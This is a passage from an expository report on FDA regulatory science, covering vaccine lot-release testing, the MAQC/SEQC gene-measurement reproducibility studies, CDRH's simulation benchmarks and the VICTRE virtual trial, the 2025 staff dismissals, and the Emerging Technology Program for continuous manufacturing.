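Supporters of lot testing can argue that it keeps government scientists practiced in the tests that companies use. A scientist who has measured hundreds of rings can better judge when a faint or uneven one makes a result unreliable. CBER's testing staff also visit manufacturers' laboratories to work out disagreements, and the protocols let the center follow changes in manufacturing long after it approves a product. But one division did most of the testing at the time of the staff presentation, so much of this practice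 did not go directly to the researcher-reviewers in other offices.

Much of the testing also repeats what manufacturers have already done, as is common in other countries. Of 29 national control laboratories in *Integrating 3Rs approaches in WHO guidelines for the batch release testing*, 22 repeated manufacturers' tests on domestic products and 15 did so on imports. Repeating a test can reveal a mistake or a false report, but not a contaminant that the test can't detect, as with the original heparin standard. It would also do little to detect live virus too sparse for either laboratory's sample to catch.

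The low failure rate in Britain suggests that repeated testing rarely catches a bad lot. But a company that expects the government to test its vaccine has a strong reason not to submit a doubtful lot, so the rate doesn't show how many bad lots there would be without the testing.

Some problems appear only after release. In 2016 vaccine makers sent the FDA 265 reports of manufacturing problems with products they had already distributed, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *Vaccine manufacturing deviation reports up by 19% in 2016, US FDA* (2017). Many were about the vaccine's appearance or broken vials, but 28 involved vaccines that failed later stability tests. Testing a fresh sample can't reliably predict whether a vaccine will weaken in storage.

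The paperwork takes companies little time. The FDA estimated it at about 18,000 hours a year across the industry, roughly the work of nine full-time employees. That estimate excludes the government's laboratory work and the cost of holding vaccine for up to six weeks. Companies have made few requests for surveillance, which suggests that most can tolerate the system, although some may not want to prepare the application.

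European governments avoid some repeat testing by sharing results. A certificate from one member state's laboratory is valid throughout the European Union, and other countries can also rely on it, according to *Independent control of COVID-19 vaccines by EU Official Control Authority Batch Release*. CBER said that American regulations did not allow it to hand the release decision to a foreign regulator, even in a pandemic.

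Critics have a stronger case when they argue that some tests are outdated. Mass spectrometry can now measure hemagglutinin without sheep antiserum and could be ready sooner for a new strain. But it can also count damaged protein that may not protect anyone, whereas the ring test responds mainly to hemagglutinin in its natural shape. Companies also set their doses using the ring test. To replace it, a company would have to show that the new test gives comparable results and persuade the FDA to change the product's license.

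Lot release adds to this inertia because CBER must either be able to run the new test or decide to rely on the company's results. The license would tie the company to the old test even if CBER did no testing. CBER's scientists have also worked on alternatives to the ring test, and their experience with that test should help them tell whether a faster one measures the same thing.

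## The MicroArray and Sequencing Quality Control studies

FDA scientists had decades of experience with the ring test for flu vaccines but far less with microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Drug companies were using microarrays by the early 2000s, but published studies conflicted on whether two laboratories would get the same result. In 2005 NCTR, the FDA's research center in Arkansas, began organizing large comparisons of results from different laboratories.

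### What a microarray measures

To use a gene, a cell copies it into messenger RNA, which carries the instructions for making a protein. A microarray is a chip with tens of thousands of spots, each holding DNA that matches a particular gene. A technician labels copies of a sample's RNA with dye and washes them over the chip, where they stick to the matching spots. The brightness of each spot under a laser indicates how much RNA the gene was producing.

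A company might compare the livers of treated and untreated rats, hoping to see gene activity change before damage is visible under a microscope. It might also look for a pattern in tumors that predicts which patients will respond to a drug.

Brightness is only an indirect measure of RNA. Chen, Hsueh and colleagues (2007), in *Reproducibility of microarray data*, approximate the relation as:

brightness = α × amount of RNA + β

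The constant *α* depends on the chip, the dye and the laser, and *β* is a background glow, partly from RNA that sticks to the wrong spot. Suppose a gene produces 100 units of RNA in untreated rats and 300 in treated ones. With no background, a chip with an *α* of 2 reads 200 and 600, and a chip with an *α* of 5 reads 500 and 1,500. Both show a threefold increase. If the first chip also has a background of 200, it reads 400 and 800, and the increase appears to be only twofold. Ratios should therefore agree better than raw readings, but not perfectly.

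### Why reviewers were unsure

Some early comparisons found that different makers' chips gave similar results, while others found little overlap between the genes each chip identified as changed. Perkel writes in *In Search of Microarray Standards* that a series of highly critical papers prompted the FDA's project. Differences between laboratories caused some of the disagreement. *Review of the literature examining the correlation among DNA microarray technologies* describes a study in which ten laboratories tested the same RNA on three kinds of chip. Ratios agreed well among the best laboratories, but the choice of laboratory could matter more than the choice of chip.

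The FDA met the same problem in companies' data. Its Voluntary Genomics Data Submission program let companies send in exploratory results and discuss them with agency scientists outside the formal review. FDA staff tried to reproduce each company's analysis and then did their own. *The FDA's Experience with Emerging Genomics Technologies* (Xu, Thakkar and colleagues, 2016) reports that even a slight change in statistical method could produce substantially different results. A reviewer whose list of genes differed from the company's could not easily tell whether the company had made a mistake, the reviewer had, or the chips were unreliable.

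### The same RNA in every laboratory

In the first phase of the MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC) project, published in 2006, laboratories using competing chips tested identical RNA samples. Sample A was a commercial human reference RNA, and sample B came from human brain. Sample C was three parts A to one part B, and sample D was the reverse. Most kinds of chip went to three laboratories, each of which tested every sample five times.

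The mixtures allowed a partial check on the measurements, even though nobody knew the true amount of each gene's RNA in A or B. A gene measured at 800 in A and 400 in B should measure 700 in C and 500 in D. Chen and colleagues later analyzed 293 chips of five kinds and found that at least 96 percent of the genes they could test on each kind followed the expected pattern.

They also measured how well different chips agreed, using correlation, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none. Correlations between kinds of chip ranged from 0.45 to 0.82 for raw readings of the same sample, and from 0.78 to 0.92 for the ratio between samples A and B. Canales, Luo and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of DNA microarray results with quantitative gene expression platforms*, checked the chips against three other ways of measuring gene activity. Chen and colleagues calculated that the typical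 correlation with one of these methods was between 0.86 and 0.89 for the A-to-B ratio.

These results gave reviewers a reason to accept microarray data in principle, and to pay more attention to ratios than to raw readings. The consortium's advice on choosing genes was more controversial. The consortium suggested ranking genes by the size of the change and applying only a loose test of statistical significance, because lists chosen this way overlapped more. In one comparison of two chips, the top 100 lists shared 64 genes when ranked by size of change, but only 14 when ranked by statistical significance.

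Chen, who also worked at NCTR, and his colleagues argued that overlap was the wrong goal. Thousands of genes really did differ between A and B, so two chips could each list 100 correct genes and have few in common. They were more worried about a drug that has no effect. With 12,091 genes, about 600 would pass a loose threshold of 5 percent by chance. Requiring a large change would remove some of them, but every gene left on the list would be a false positive. A regulator needs a method that usually lists no genes when a drug has no effect, and comparing samples A and B could not test for that.

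### Were the samples too easy?

Critics were right to call the first samples easy. According to Chen and colleagues' figures, about two-thirds of the genes differed clearly between A and B on at least two kinds of chip, far more than in a typical experiment. Some differed a thousandfold. Such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get, even if the chips give different results for many individual genes. The laboratories also tested the same tubes of RNA repeatedly, whereas the rats or patients in a company's study differ from one another. *Performance comparison of two microarray platforms to assess differential gene expression* noted that the project had not tried to answer a biological question.

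Easy samples were still a sensible place to start. If the chips had given conflicting results for brain RNA and a general reference RNA, the FDA could have stopped there. But consistent results on these samples were weak evidence that results would also be consistent for a drug that slightly changes the activity of a few hundred genes. The first phase also included a separate rat toxicology study, which was closer to what a company might submit.

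### Predictions about patients nobody had seen

The second phase tested models that use gene activity to predict an outcome, such as whether a cancer patient will survive. Thirty-six teams from companies, universities and government built more than 30,000 models, as the consortium reported in *The MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC)-II study of common practices* (2010). They used six data sets to predict 13 outcomes, which were labeled only A to M.

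Only the project leader knew that four of the outcomes were controls. Two were the patients' sex, which is easy to predict from gene activity, and two were random labels, which no model could predict better than chance. Each team submitted an analysis plan for review by other participants and a group of FDA and industry statisticians, but it could ignore their advice. The team then built its models on one set of samples and froze them before the organizers released a second set for testing. Later the teams swapped the two sets and repeated the exercise.

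The second set mattered because a model can score well on the samples used to build it. For example, if a team chooses genes using data from every patient and then tests the model on some of those patients, the test is not independent. The consortium found this kind of bias in some models whose early scores were much too high.

It scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which counts true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

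MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect model has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and guessing gives an MCC of about 0. Accuracy would have been misleading. In the training data for survival from neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, 22 patients were in one group and 216 in the other, so a model that put everyone in the larger group would be 91 percent accurate. A model that correctly identified 11 of the 22 but wrongly put 11 other patients in the smaller group would also be 91 percent accurate. The first model has an MCC of 0 by convention, and the second has an MCC of 0.45.

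Seventeen teams attempted all 13 predictions. These are some of their median scores on the unseen samples:

| What the teams predicted | Median MCC |
|---|---|
| Sex of neuroblastoma patients (control) | 0.97 |
| Sex of multiple myeloma patients (control) | 0.83 |
| Liver damage in rats | 0.82 |
| Estrogen receptor status of breast tumors | 0.75 |
| Neuroblastoma patients' survival without relapse | 0.49 |
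| Breast cancer patients' response to treatment before surgery | 0.31 |
| Multiple myeloma patients' survival | 0.13 |
| Random labels (two controls) | 0.02 and −0.04 |

The outcome being predicted accounted for more than 65 percent of the variation in scores, and every other factor accounted for less than 8 percent. Changing the algorithm usually made little difference. Excluding the random labels, teams' average scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.53. The best teams came mainly from companies with years of experience, while many of the weakest were graduate students or researchers new to the work.

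Even teams using the same algorithm got different results. Four teams used an algorithm that classifies a patient by looking at the most similar patients in the training data. One team always used the three most similar patients, while another tried anything from three to 15. The consortium found that standard written descriptions left out many of these settings. A reviewer can therefore learn very little about whether a company's model works from the fact that it uses a well-known algorithm.

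The controls caught errors that would otherwise have been hard to spot. One team scored only 0.05 when predicting the sex of the myeloma patients, probably because of a simple mistake in its analysis. The controls also exposed errors in the hospital data. Nearly every model misclassified the sex of the same eight neuroblastoma patients, and the consortium checked their records and found that three were wrong.

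Because the teams chose their own methods, the second phase was more of a survey than a controlled experiment. Some results were also discouraging for companies, since gene activity seemed to predict some outcomes little better than ordinary clinical information did. *Selecting a single model or combining multiple models for microarray-based classifier development* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2011) gave the difficulty of predicting some outcomes as a major reason why microarray tests had been slow to reach patients.

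### From chips to sequencing

Sequencing machines can read fragments of RNA and count how many came from each gene, so they can find RNA that no chip was designed to detect. The project's third phase, Sequencing Quality Control (SEQC), tested three kinds of machine on samples A to D, with synthetic RNA added as a further check. *A comprehensive assessment of RNA-seq accuracy, reproducibility and information content* (2014) reported that ratios were again accurate and reproducible when analysts filtered the data properly, but that measurements of absolute amounts were not.

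Xu and colleagues reported that as many as 10,000 genes could appear to differ between laboratories that measured the same sample on the same kind of machine. *variancePartition*, a reanalysis of part of the data, attributed about 3 percent of the variation in the typical gene to the laboratory and 87.5 percent to the choice of sample. But the samples were so different that almost any laboratory effect would look small beside them. If a company tested its treated rats in one laboratory and its untreated rats in another, even a small laboratory effect could make many genes falsely appear to respond to the treatment. A reviewer should ask whether the same laboratory tested both groups.

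The third phase also partly answered the complaint about easy samples. Researchers gave rats 15 chemicals and analyzed their livers with both microarrays and sequencing. The two methods agreed better when a chemical had a strong effect. They agreed on about 75 percent of changes in very active genes but only 35 percent in genes with little activity, where sequencing was probably more accurate. The critics were therefore right that agreement on samples A and B was weak evidence about harder cases.

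The results also depended on the choice of software. Five ways of analyzing the same data together found 2.6 million possible new junctions, the places where a cell joins pieces of RNA, but all five agreed on only 32 percent of them. The consortium picked 136 junctions with strong support on two kinds of machine and checked them with another method, which confirmed more than 80 percent. A company that reports a new junction using one program and one machine has much weaker evidence than this.

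### How rare a mutation can a test find?

The fourth phase, which ran from 2016 to 2021, turned mainly to DNA. *The Sequencing Quality Control 2 study* (Mercer, Xu and colleagues, 2021) summarized work by more than 300 scientists from 150 organizations. For inherited differences in DNA, the scientists tried more than 50 combinations of software and found that the software affected agreement between laboratories more than any other factor.

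Cancer tests need to find mutations present in only a small share of the DNA. The consortium mixed DNA from different cell lines in chosen proportions to make reference samples in which it knew how common each mutation should be. Laboratories could use these samples to check whether they found the expected mutations. The consortium also preserved some samples in formalin, as hospitals do with tumors, and found that longer treatment damaged the DNA more. It made synthetic DNA for repetitive stretches of the genome that are hard to read.

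Five leading tests for tumor DNA in blood, run in 12 laboratories, became increasingly unreliable when a mutation was in less than 0.5 percent of the DNA. The samples contained too little DNA, and reading it more times did not help. Suppose a blood sample yields 1,000 copies of a gene. If 0.1 percent of the copies in the patient's blood carry a mutation, the sample will contain one mutated copy on average and, by the Poisson formula, none at all 37 percent of the time. A test that needs three mutated copies to rule out a reading error will miss the mutation 92 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent if 0.5 percent of the copies are mutated. Reviewers can therefore question a company that claims to detect much rarer mutations without using more blood or a better way of capturing DNA.

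### What reached the reviewers

The first phase had the most direct effect on regulation. The FDA used papers from that phase in guidance on how companies should submit genomic data, which accompanied earlier guidance that the voluntary program had helped to shape. According to *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Toxicogenomics Integrated with Environmental Sciences*, a draft was already out for comment when Weida Tong of NCTR presented the work of more than 130 scientists from 51 organizations at a 2007 conference. Mercer and colleagues wrote that the project's findings also went into draft guidance on diagnostic tests and on using databases of genetic variants.

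Companies can buy many of the reference materials, and laboratories use the original RNA samples to check their staff and equipment. The effect on individual reviews is less clear. Xu and colleagues, who all worked at NCTR, did not say how many voluntary submissions there were, give an example of a decision that came out differently, or describe any formal training for reviewers. FDA staff who reanalyzed companies' data presumably learned a lot from it, but what they learned would not have reached every reviewer who later received such data.

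### Always a few years behind

The results often came late. Researchers had been using microarrays for about ten years when the project began, and the FDA had approved at least two tests based on them before the second phase's results came out in 2010. One was MammaPrint, which estimates the risk that breast cancer will spread. The new sequencing machines went on sale in 2005, but SEQC didn't begin until 2010, and its main results came out in 2014.

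The delay mattered less than it might seem from these dates, because some of the microarray work also applied to sequencing. The third phase reused the first phase's RNA samples, and ratios were still preferred. SEQC also found that models built on microarray data could accurately classify samples that had been sequenced, so companies did not have to discard their older data. But the 2014 results came too late for a reviewer who had to judge a sequencing test in 2011.

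### What the FDA contributed

Outside laboratories did much of the work. The main sequencing sites included Cornell, the Mayo Clinic and the drug company Novartis, and participants in the second phase donated their time and materials. Supporters of outside research want an arrangement close to this, in which the FDA chooses the question and others run the experiments. NCTR's scientists still had to know the technology well enough to design the comparisons and, in Chen's case, to challenge the consortium's conclusions in print.

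The FDA's main advantage was that it didn't sell chips or sequencing machines. A manufacturer organizing its own comparison would have struggled to persuade rivals to join or accept the results. Companies also had good reason to join a study that might affect how the FDA judged their data. Universities could be neutral too, and the earlier ten-laboratory comparison had reached a similar conclusion about ratios without the FDA running it. But that study was much smaller and did not directly inform the agency's guidance.

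Shared samples allowed comparisons between laboratories that would otherwise have tested different things. Blinding was at least as important, because a team that already has the answers can adjust its model to match them, even unintentionally. Someone outside the teams had to keep the test data and hidden controls secret. An independent university could have filled this role, but not a company checking its own model.

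The consortium later published all six data sets from the second phase so that others could check their software against them. Anyone can now tune a model to those data, so the FDA would need data from new patients to run another blinded test.

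## Keeping pace with new devices and manufacturing methods

By the time NCTR had finished comparing one kind of gene test, companies were often using another. Reviewers of medical devices and drug factories also have to judge technology that changes quickly. To help them, CDRH has engineers who run experiments and advise reviewers, and CDER invites companies to discuss a new manufacturing method with the agency before they apply to use it.

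### Engineers on call

CDRH's engineers work in its Office of Science and Engineering Laboratories (OSEL). A reviewer reviewing an application for a heart pump, for example, can ask an OSEL engineer whether the company tested the pump correctly. OSEL also does forensic investigations, according to the FDA.

The office contributes to more than 3,000 premarket reviews a year, or about 12 every working day, according to slides by its director, Margerrison, in *Regulatory Science Tools for accelerating innovation in Toxicology Reviews*. At the time, it had up to 180 visiting scientists and 55,000 square feet of laboratories, about an eighth of the laboratory space CBER reports. With so many reviews, engineers can't set up a new experiment for most applications. The research has to be done beforehand and be general enough to help with products that nobody has submitted yet.

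OSEL also publishes tools for companies. The FDA's *Science & Engineering Laboratories* describes a catalog of more than 100, including laboratory methods and phantoms. Phantoms are objects that imitate part of the body so that engineers can test a scanner without a patient. A company that uses a published phantom doesn't have to design its own, and reviewers can more easily compare the company's results with a competitor's.

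The FDA won't necessarily accept results from these tools, however. CDRH has not evaluated whether they suit any particular use, according to Emergo by UL, a consultancy that summarized the center's 2025 report. Only 19 device development tools had passed the formal qualification process for a stated use. The agency generally recommends that companies ask for feedback before relying on the others.

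RAPS's *CDRH lab chief encourages stakeholders to suggest regulatory science tools* reports that Margerrison has invited companies to suggest tools for OSEL to develop. Their suggestions should keep the work relevant to real products. But as with C-Path's projects, OSEL's own engineers still have to come up with the tests that companies would rather not have.

### Twenty-eight simulations of one nozzle

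Devices that pump or filter blood can tear red blood cells apart (hemolysis). Engineers try to predict this damage with computational fluid dynamics, which divides the space inside a device into small volumes and calculates the fluid's speed and pressure in each. A simulation is cheaper than building prototypes and can model flow in gaps too narrow for instruments to reach. But in the 2000s, reviewers had little basis for deciding how far to trust a simulation.

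With money from the Critical Path Initiative, FDA engineers and outside partners designed a simple test using a tube 12 millimeters wide, with a throat in the middle 4 millimeters wide and 40 millimeters long. The width changed suddenly at one end of the throat and gradually, through a cone, at the other. The throat has a third of the tube's diameter and so a ninth of its area, so fluid must move nine times as fast there.

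Whether the fluid moves smoothly or breaks into turbulence depends mainly on the Reynolds number:

Re = density × speed × diameter / viscosity

The FDA specified five flow rates and a fluid with about the density and viscosity of blood. Reynolds numbers in the throat ranged from 500 to 6,500, and average speeds there from 0.4 to 5.4 meters per second. The flow is smooth at a Reynolds number of 500 and turbulent at the highest rates. At around 2,000 it can be either, because a small disturbance may die out or grow.

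In *Multilaboratory Particle Image Velocimetry Analysis of the FDA Benchmark Nozzle Model*, Hariharan, Day and colleagues (2011) reported flow measurements that three laboratories made in transparent copies of the nozzle. The method uses tiny particles that drift with the fluid. A laser lights them twice in quick succession, a camera photographs them each time, and the distance they move between photographs gives the speed. The laboratories' results agreed to within 10 percent except near the transition to turbulence, where small differences at the inlet affected the measurements.

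Meanwhile, 28 groups from around the world simulated the same nozzle without seeing the measurements. Many did well when the flow was smooth. Only two groups matched the measured speed along the center of the tube at any of the higher flow rates, according to Zmijanovic, Mendez and colleagues (2016) in *About the Numerical Robustness of Biomedical Benchmark Cases*.

The disagreement was much worse for shear stress, the force per unit area with which the moving fluid drags on the wall. In *Results of FDA's First Interlaboratory Computational Study of a Nozzle*, Stewart, Hariharan and colleagues compared predictions of the peak stress where the tube suddenly narrows, relative to the stress a little farther along. The predictions varied about a hundredfold. Even groups that used the same software and turbulence model differed by more than a factor of ten.

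Errors in shear stress matter because many engineers estimate blood damage with a formula of this kind:

damage ∝ (shear stress)ᵃ × (exposure time)ᵇ

If *a* is 2, a tenfold error in stress becomes a hundredfold error in damage. Two competent engineers could therefore simulate the same pump and disagree about whether it is safe. As with the gene-activity models in NCTR's study, a reviewer learns very little from the name of the software.

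The FDA then repeated the exercise with a simple blood pump, which Malinauskas (2017) describes. The agency received 24 simulations. About 57 percent of the pressure predictions were within one standard deviation of the measured average. The stream leaving the pump was harder to predict. Of the 12 simulations in the published comparison, seven correctly predicted that it would flow toward the outer wall of the outlet, but only two predicted both its position and its speed correctly.

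Only eight of the 24 submissions included a prediction of hemolysis, and three of those contained figures that contradicted each other. The FDA's blood tests were an imprecise standard for comparison. Results varied a great deal under the same conditions, and the researchers could not statistically distinguish the damage at four of the six operating conditions. The pump study was good evidence that engineers disagreed about blood damage, but it did little to establish who was right.

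Outside researchers have since used the nozzle measurements to improve their methods. Because the measurements are public, a researcher can adjust a simulation until it matches them. Zmijanovic and colleagues in France tried to avoid this by choosing their settings as if they had not seen the results. They found that the fineness of the grid and other numerical choices still changed where the simulated flow became turbulent. Adding small disturbances at the inlet, as a real pump or pipe would, made the predictions more stable.

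### A breast-imaging trial without patients

In a more ambitious project, OSEL's imaging scientists simulated an entire clinical trial on a computer. Badano, Graff and colleagues (2018) called it the Virtual Imaging Clinical Trial for Regulatory Evaluation, or VICTRE, in *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*.

An ordinary digital mammogram is a flat X-ray image, so healthy tissue in front of or behind a tumor can hide it. Tomosynthesis takes X-rays from many angles and combines them into slices. Siemens had already run a human trial to support its application to replace mammography with tomosynthesis on one of its machines. The trial took about four years. Women at seven sites had both scans, which meant two doses of radiation, and 31 radiologists read the images.

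For the virtual version, the researchers generated 3,000 breasts with random arrangements of fat, glands, ducts and blood vessels, in four categories of density. They excluded 14 because of computing errors. About two-thirds of the remaining 2,986 had cancerous lesions, either a star-shaped mass 5 millimeters across or a cluster of five tiny calcium specks called microcalcifications. The software compressed each breast as a technician would, then simulated X-rays passing through it to a model of the Siemens detector.

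The researchers used thirty computer programs in place of the radiologists. They trained each program on 100 pairs of images with and without a lesion, then had it classify small regions of new images as containing a lesion or not. They scored the results by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The FDA had also used this measure for kidney markers.

| | Human trial | Virtual trial |
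|---|---|---|
| Patients | 326 women | 2,986 virtual patients |
| Readers | 31 radiologists | 30 programs |
| Time taken | About 4 years | 1.75 years |
| Score with mammography | 0.818 | 0.901 |
| Score with tomosynthesis | 0.861 | 0.960 |
| Gain from tomosynthesis, all lesions | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| Gain, masses | 0.065 | 0.090 |
| Gain, microcalcifications | −0.047 | 0.027 |

The number of women is from the paper's detailed account of the human trial. Its introduction gives 400.

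Tomosynthesis performed better overall in both trials, and Badano and colleagues concluded that the FDA would have reached a similar decision from the virtual one. But this test was easy to pass, because the human trial's standard error was 0.017 and the true gain could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.01 to 0.076. A simulation that predicted almost any modest improvement would have agreed with it.

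For microcalcifications, radiologists did slightly worse with tomosynthesis, although the difference could have been due to chance, while the programs did better. By the same calculation, the plausible range for the radiologists is −0.110 to 0.016, which excludes the virtual result of 0.027. Badano and colleagues considered the two trials consistent because tomosynthesis helped more with masses than with microcalcifications in both. That is a generous reading, since the microcalcification results went in opposite directions.

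The researchers offered several explanations. The human trial counted any lesion containing calcium as calcified, and it used two views of each breast, while the simulation used one. Real patients, unlike virtual ones, may also move slightly during the scan, which blurs a tiny speck more easily than a mass. If movement was the cause, the simulation left out something that affects the lesions that are hardest to see.

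Scores were high in the virtual trial because the task was easier. The programs knew where to look, whereas a radiologist has to search the whole breast. All the virtual masses also had the same shape, and the trial left out two types of lesion that made up about 15 percent of those in the human trial. The researchers had adjusted the lesions in advance so that mammography would score about as well as in published studies. The mammography score was therefore not a prediction, but the gain from tomosynthesis was, because the researchers didn't look at tomosynthesis results while making the adjustments.

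Badano and colleagues estimated that VICTRE needed a third of the resources of the human trial. The main computation took about two weeks, and nobody received any radiation. They published all the code, so a company could adapt it for another machine. Every author worked at OSEL, and the human trial had finished before they ran the virtual one, so a stronger test would be to publish the virtual result before anyone knows the human one.

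### When a simulation counts as evidence

In November 2023, CDRH published its final guidance on this question, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. Malinauskas credits the nozzle and pump studies with helping to develop an earlier FDA guidance document on how companies should report simulations. The 2023 guidance extends a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), whose draft covered many of the same checks that the nozzle study had led FDA engineers to recommend.

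*Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (Pathmanathan, 2024), a webinar for companies, explains the guidance's nine steps. A company begins with a specific question about the real world, such as whether an implant will resist cracking under the worst expected load. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The company then states what the simulation will contribute to the answer and what other evidence it will use, such as physical tests that bend the implant until it breaks.

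Next, the company rates the model's risk based on its influence on a decision and the consequence of getting that decision wrong, as under M15, and plans its evidence to match that risk. The company should show that the software solves the equations correctly (verification) and that the equations describe reality (validation). A low-risk model might need a comparison with one physical sample, while a riskier one might need enough samples for a statistical test.

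The company can show this plan to the FDA before doing the work. Afterward, it has to judge whether the evidence it obtained is good enough and explain its reasoning in a report.

A company might rely only on a simulation to claim that its heart pump doesn't damage blood. The model would then have a large influence and a mistake could kill someone, so the company would need measurements of blood damage in a very similar pump. The model has much less influence if the company uses it only to choose which speeds to test with real blood. The nozzle results suggest that this distinction is sensible. Engineers' simulations disagreed about the stress in a simple tube, so a simulation should not be the only evidence that a pump doesn't damage blood, but it may still show which operating speed is worst.

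The guidance doesn't specify how much credibility a submission needs, so it can be used for devices ranging from stents to spinal rods. But reviewers are left with the hardest judgment, and they will often need an OSEL engineer to say whether a comparison is close enough. Hariharan, D'Souza and colleagues (2017), in *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques*, wrote that deciding how similar a model and an experiment have to be is a major challenge.

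OSEL also gained people from the benchmark studies who could help with such judgments. The panel for the 2024 webinar included Brent Craven, an FDA engineer who worked on the pump study, and Kenneth Aycock, who had worked on the pump at Pennsylvania State University before joining OSEL. Aycock's move supports the Science Board's argument about CBER that research helps the agency recruit.

VICTRE has a weaker connection to the rules. Pathmanathan used it as an example of a virtual trial, but one comparison with one human trial can't establish when such trials are reliable. OSEL is still working on the underlying problems. The FDA's *Credibility of Computational Models Program* states that many existing models lack rigorous evaluation and that good measurements from inside the human body are scarce. One current project compares how different laboratories simulate the bending of spinal rods.

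### Devices that learn from data

The 2023 guidance covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms. It does not apply to standalone artificial intelligence, such as a program trained on thousands of scans to mark possible tumors. An engineer can check a fluid simulation against the equations of fluid flow, but no equations describe what a tumor looks like. The main evidence for such a program therefore has to come from patients whose scans were not used to train it, as in the second phase of NCTR's microarray project.

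The FDA's *Medical Device Regulatory Science Research Programs Conducted by OSEL* lists artificial intelligence and machine learning as one of the office's research areas, and some of the office's imaging work applies directly to it. VICTRE used a free program called iMRMC to calculate the uncertainty in its results when many readers had looked at the same cases. If 30 radiologists read the same 100 scans, the result is less reliable than 3,000 independent readings, because an unusual scan may mislead all of them. A company that compares radiologists' performance with and without an AI program has to allow for this too.

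Virtual patients might also help reviewers test such programs. Researchers insert the tumors themselves, so they know which virtual breasts have one, and they can make as many rare cases as they need. But an AI program that finds VICTRE's single shape of mass could still miss the varied tumors of real patients. A good result on virtual patients would therefore be weak evidence that the program works in a hospital, though a bad result would be a useful warning.

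### Dismissals and recalls in 2025

CDRH's capacity for this work shrank in February 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed many FDA employees who were still on probation. Michael Gaba, a lawyer who works on FDA matters, told RAPS that 200 device staff had lost their jobs. The head of the industry's main trade group had heard that the number was between 230 and 240, according to MedTech Dive. Either number is roughly a tenth of the center's staff.

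Probationary employees are mostly recent hires, and CDRH had been hiring people to work on its newest subjects. The dismissals included AI researchers and scientists with doctorates who helped evaluate imaging devices, according to Fierce Biotech's *Trump administration layoffs hit FDA's device center*. Dismissing probationary employees therefore removed some of the expertise that CDRH had most recently been trying to add.

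The agency began recalling people within about a week. Reuters reported that it planned to rehire around 300 across the FDA. They included employees who reviewed AI imaging software and two of the three people dismissed from the digital health office, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA works to reverse layoffs, rehire lost staff*. The recalls followed pressure from the device industry, whose fees help pay for reviewers, according to Fortune (2025).

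It is unclear how many of OSEL's scientists left or came back. Device companies have a more immediate reason to fight for the reviewers who handle their applications than for an engineer who measures the flow in a nozzle. Jay Vaishnav, a former OSEL manager who now works for an imaging company, told RAPS that it takes about two years to train a good reviewer and that she also worried about losing research scientists. Some recalled employees may have faced dismissal again in April, when the administration cut about 3,500 more FDA jobs.

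### Tablets that never stop moving

CDER's reviewers needed help with continuous manufacturing, a change in how companies make tablets. In the traditional method, workers mix a batch of powder, stop, test it, and move it to the next machine. In continuous manufacturing, powder flows in at one end of a line and tablets come out at the other. The line can run as long as the company needs, and sensors check the product as it moves.

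This changes what a reviewer has to ask. If a feeder briefly delivers too much of the drug, nobody can throw out "the batch," so the line has to recognize the affected tablets and divert them. How many it should divert depends on how the blender spreads the mistake out. For a blender that mixes perfectly, the excess in the powder coming out after *t* minutes is roughly:

excess out = excess in × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

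Here τ is the average time that powder spends in the blender, which is the amount it holds divided by the flow rate.

In an invented example, a continuous line makes 20 kilograms of half-gram tablets an hour and its blender holds 1 kilogram, so powder spends an average of three minutes in the blender. This average time is called τ. The feeder adds 20 percent too much drug for one minute, and the excess in the powder leaving the blender peaks at 5.7 percent. If the limit is 5 percent, about 340 tablets are over it. If the blender holds only half a kilogram, the peak is 9.7 percent and more than 1,000 tablets are over the limit. A company that was wrong about its blender could therefore divert too few tablets and sell some that were over the limit. A reviewer used to batch manufacturing might not ask how the company had measured τ.

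### The Emerging Technology Program

Companies worried that unfamiliar methods like this would delay their applications while reviewers learned about them. CDER set up its Emerging Technology Program in 2014 to address this concern, according to the FDA's *Emerging Technology Program (ETP)*. The agency issued draft guidance on the program in December 2015. It finished the guidance in 2017 and also gave its reviewers internal instructions for handling these applications, as Pink Sheet's *FDA Clarifies Scope Of Its Emerging Technology Program* (2017) reported.

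The program is open to companies that plan to use a new technology in an application to CDER, whether to begin human trials or to sell a new drug, biologic or generic, according to the FDA. The technology must have the potential to improve the product's quality or safety. It must also include something the agency has little experience of reviewing or inspecting, according to the FDA's *How to Participate in Emerging Technology Program (ETP)*. This could be a new dosage form, a new process or a new way of testing during production.

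A company had to send a request of no more than five pages at least three months before its planned application, according to PPD (2018), a research contractor for drug companies. If the FDA accepts the request, the company can meet the program's team and other reviewers in person. They can discuss the technology in general, without a particular drug in mind, according to the FDA's *Benefits of ETP*. The reviewers advise on what the manufacturing section of the application should cover.

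The team may also visit the site before the company applies. One FDA official urged companies with continuous lines to request such a review early to avoid expensive mistakes in design or construction, according to Citeline's *FDA Suggests Preoperational Review Meetings Before Submitting NDAs For Continuous Manufacturing*. Once the application arrives, team members help assess it and take part in the inspection before approval. The same team appears to follow a technology through all of these stages, based on FDA slides.

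According to the FDA, a technology "graduates" to ordinary review once the team has enough experience of it and the agency has approved several products that use it. Team members then train other reviewers. The first technology to graduate was continuous direct compression, in which a production line feeds and blends powders and presses them straight into tablets. It entered the program in 2015 and graduated in 2021, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights, a trade publication. By May 2026 the FDA had approved 17 drugs made by continuous manufacturing (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official*).

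These approvals show that the FDA could learn to review an unfamiliar process, but not that the program made the reviews faster or better. Companies choose whether to apply to the program, and those with the strongest engineering teams may be the most likely to try a new process. A fair comparison would need similar products from similar companies, only some of which had received early advice.

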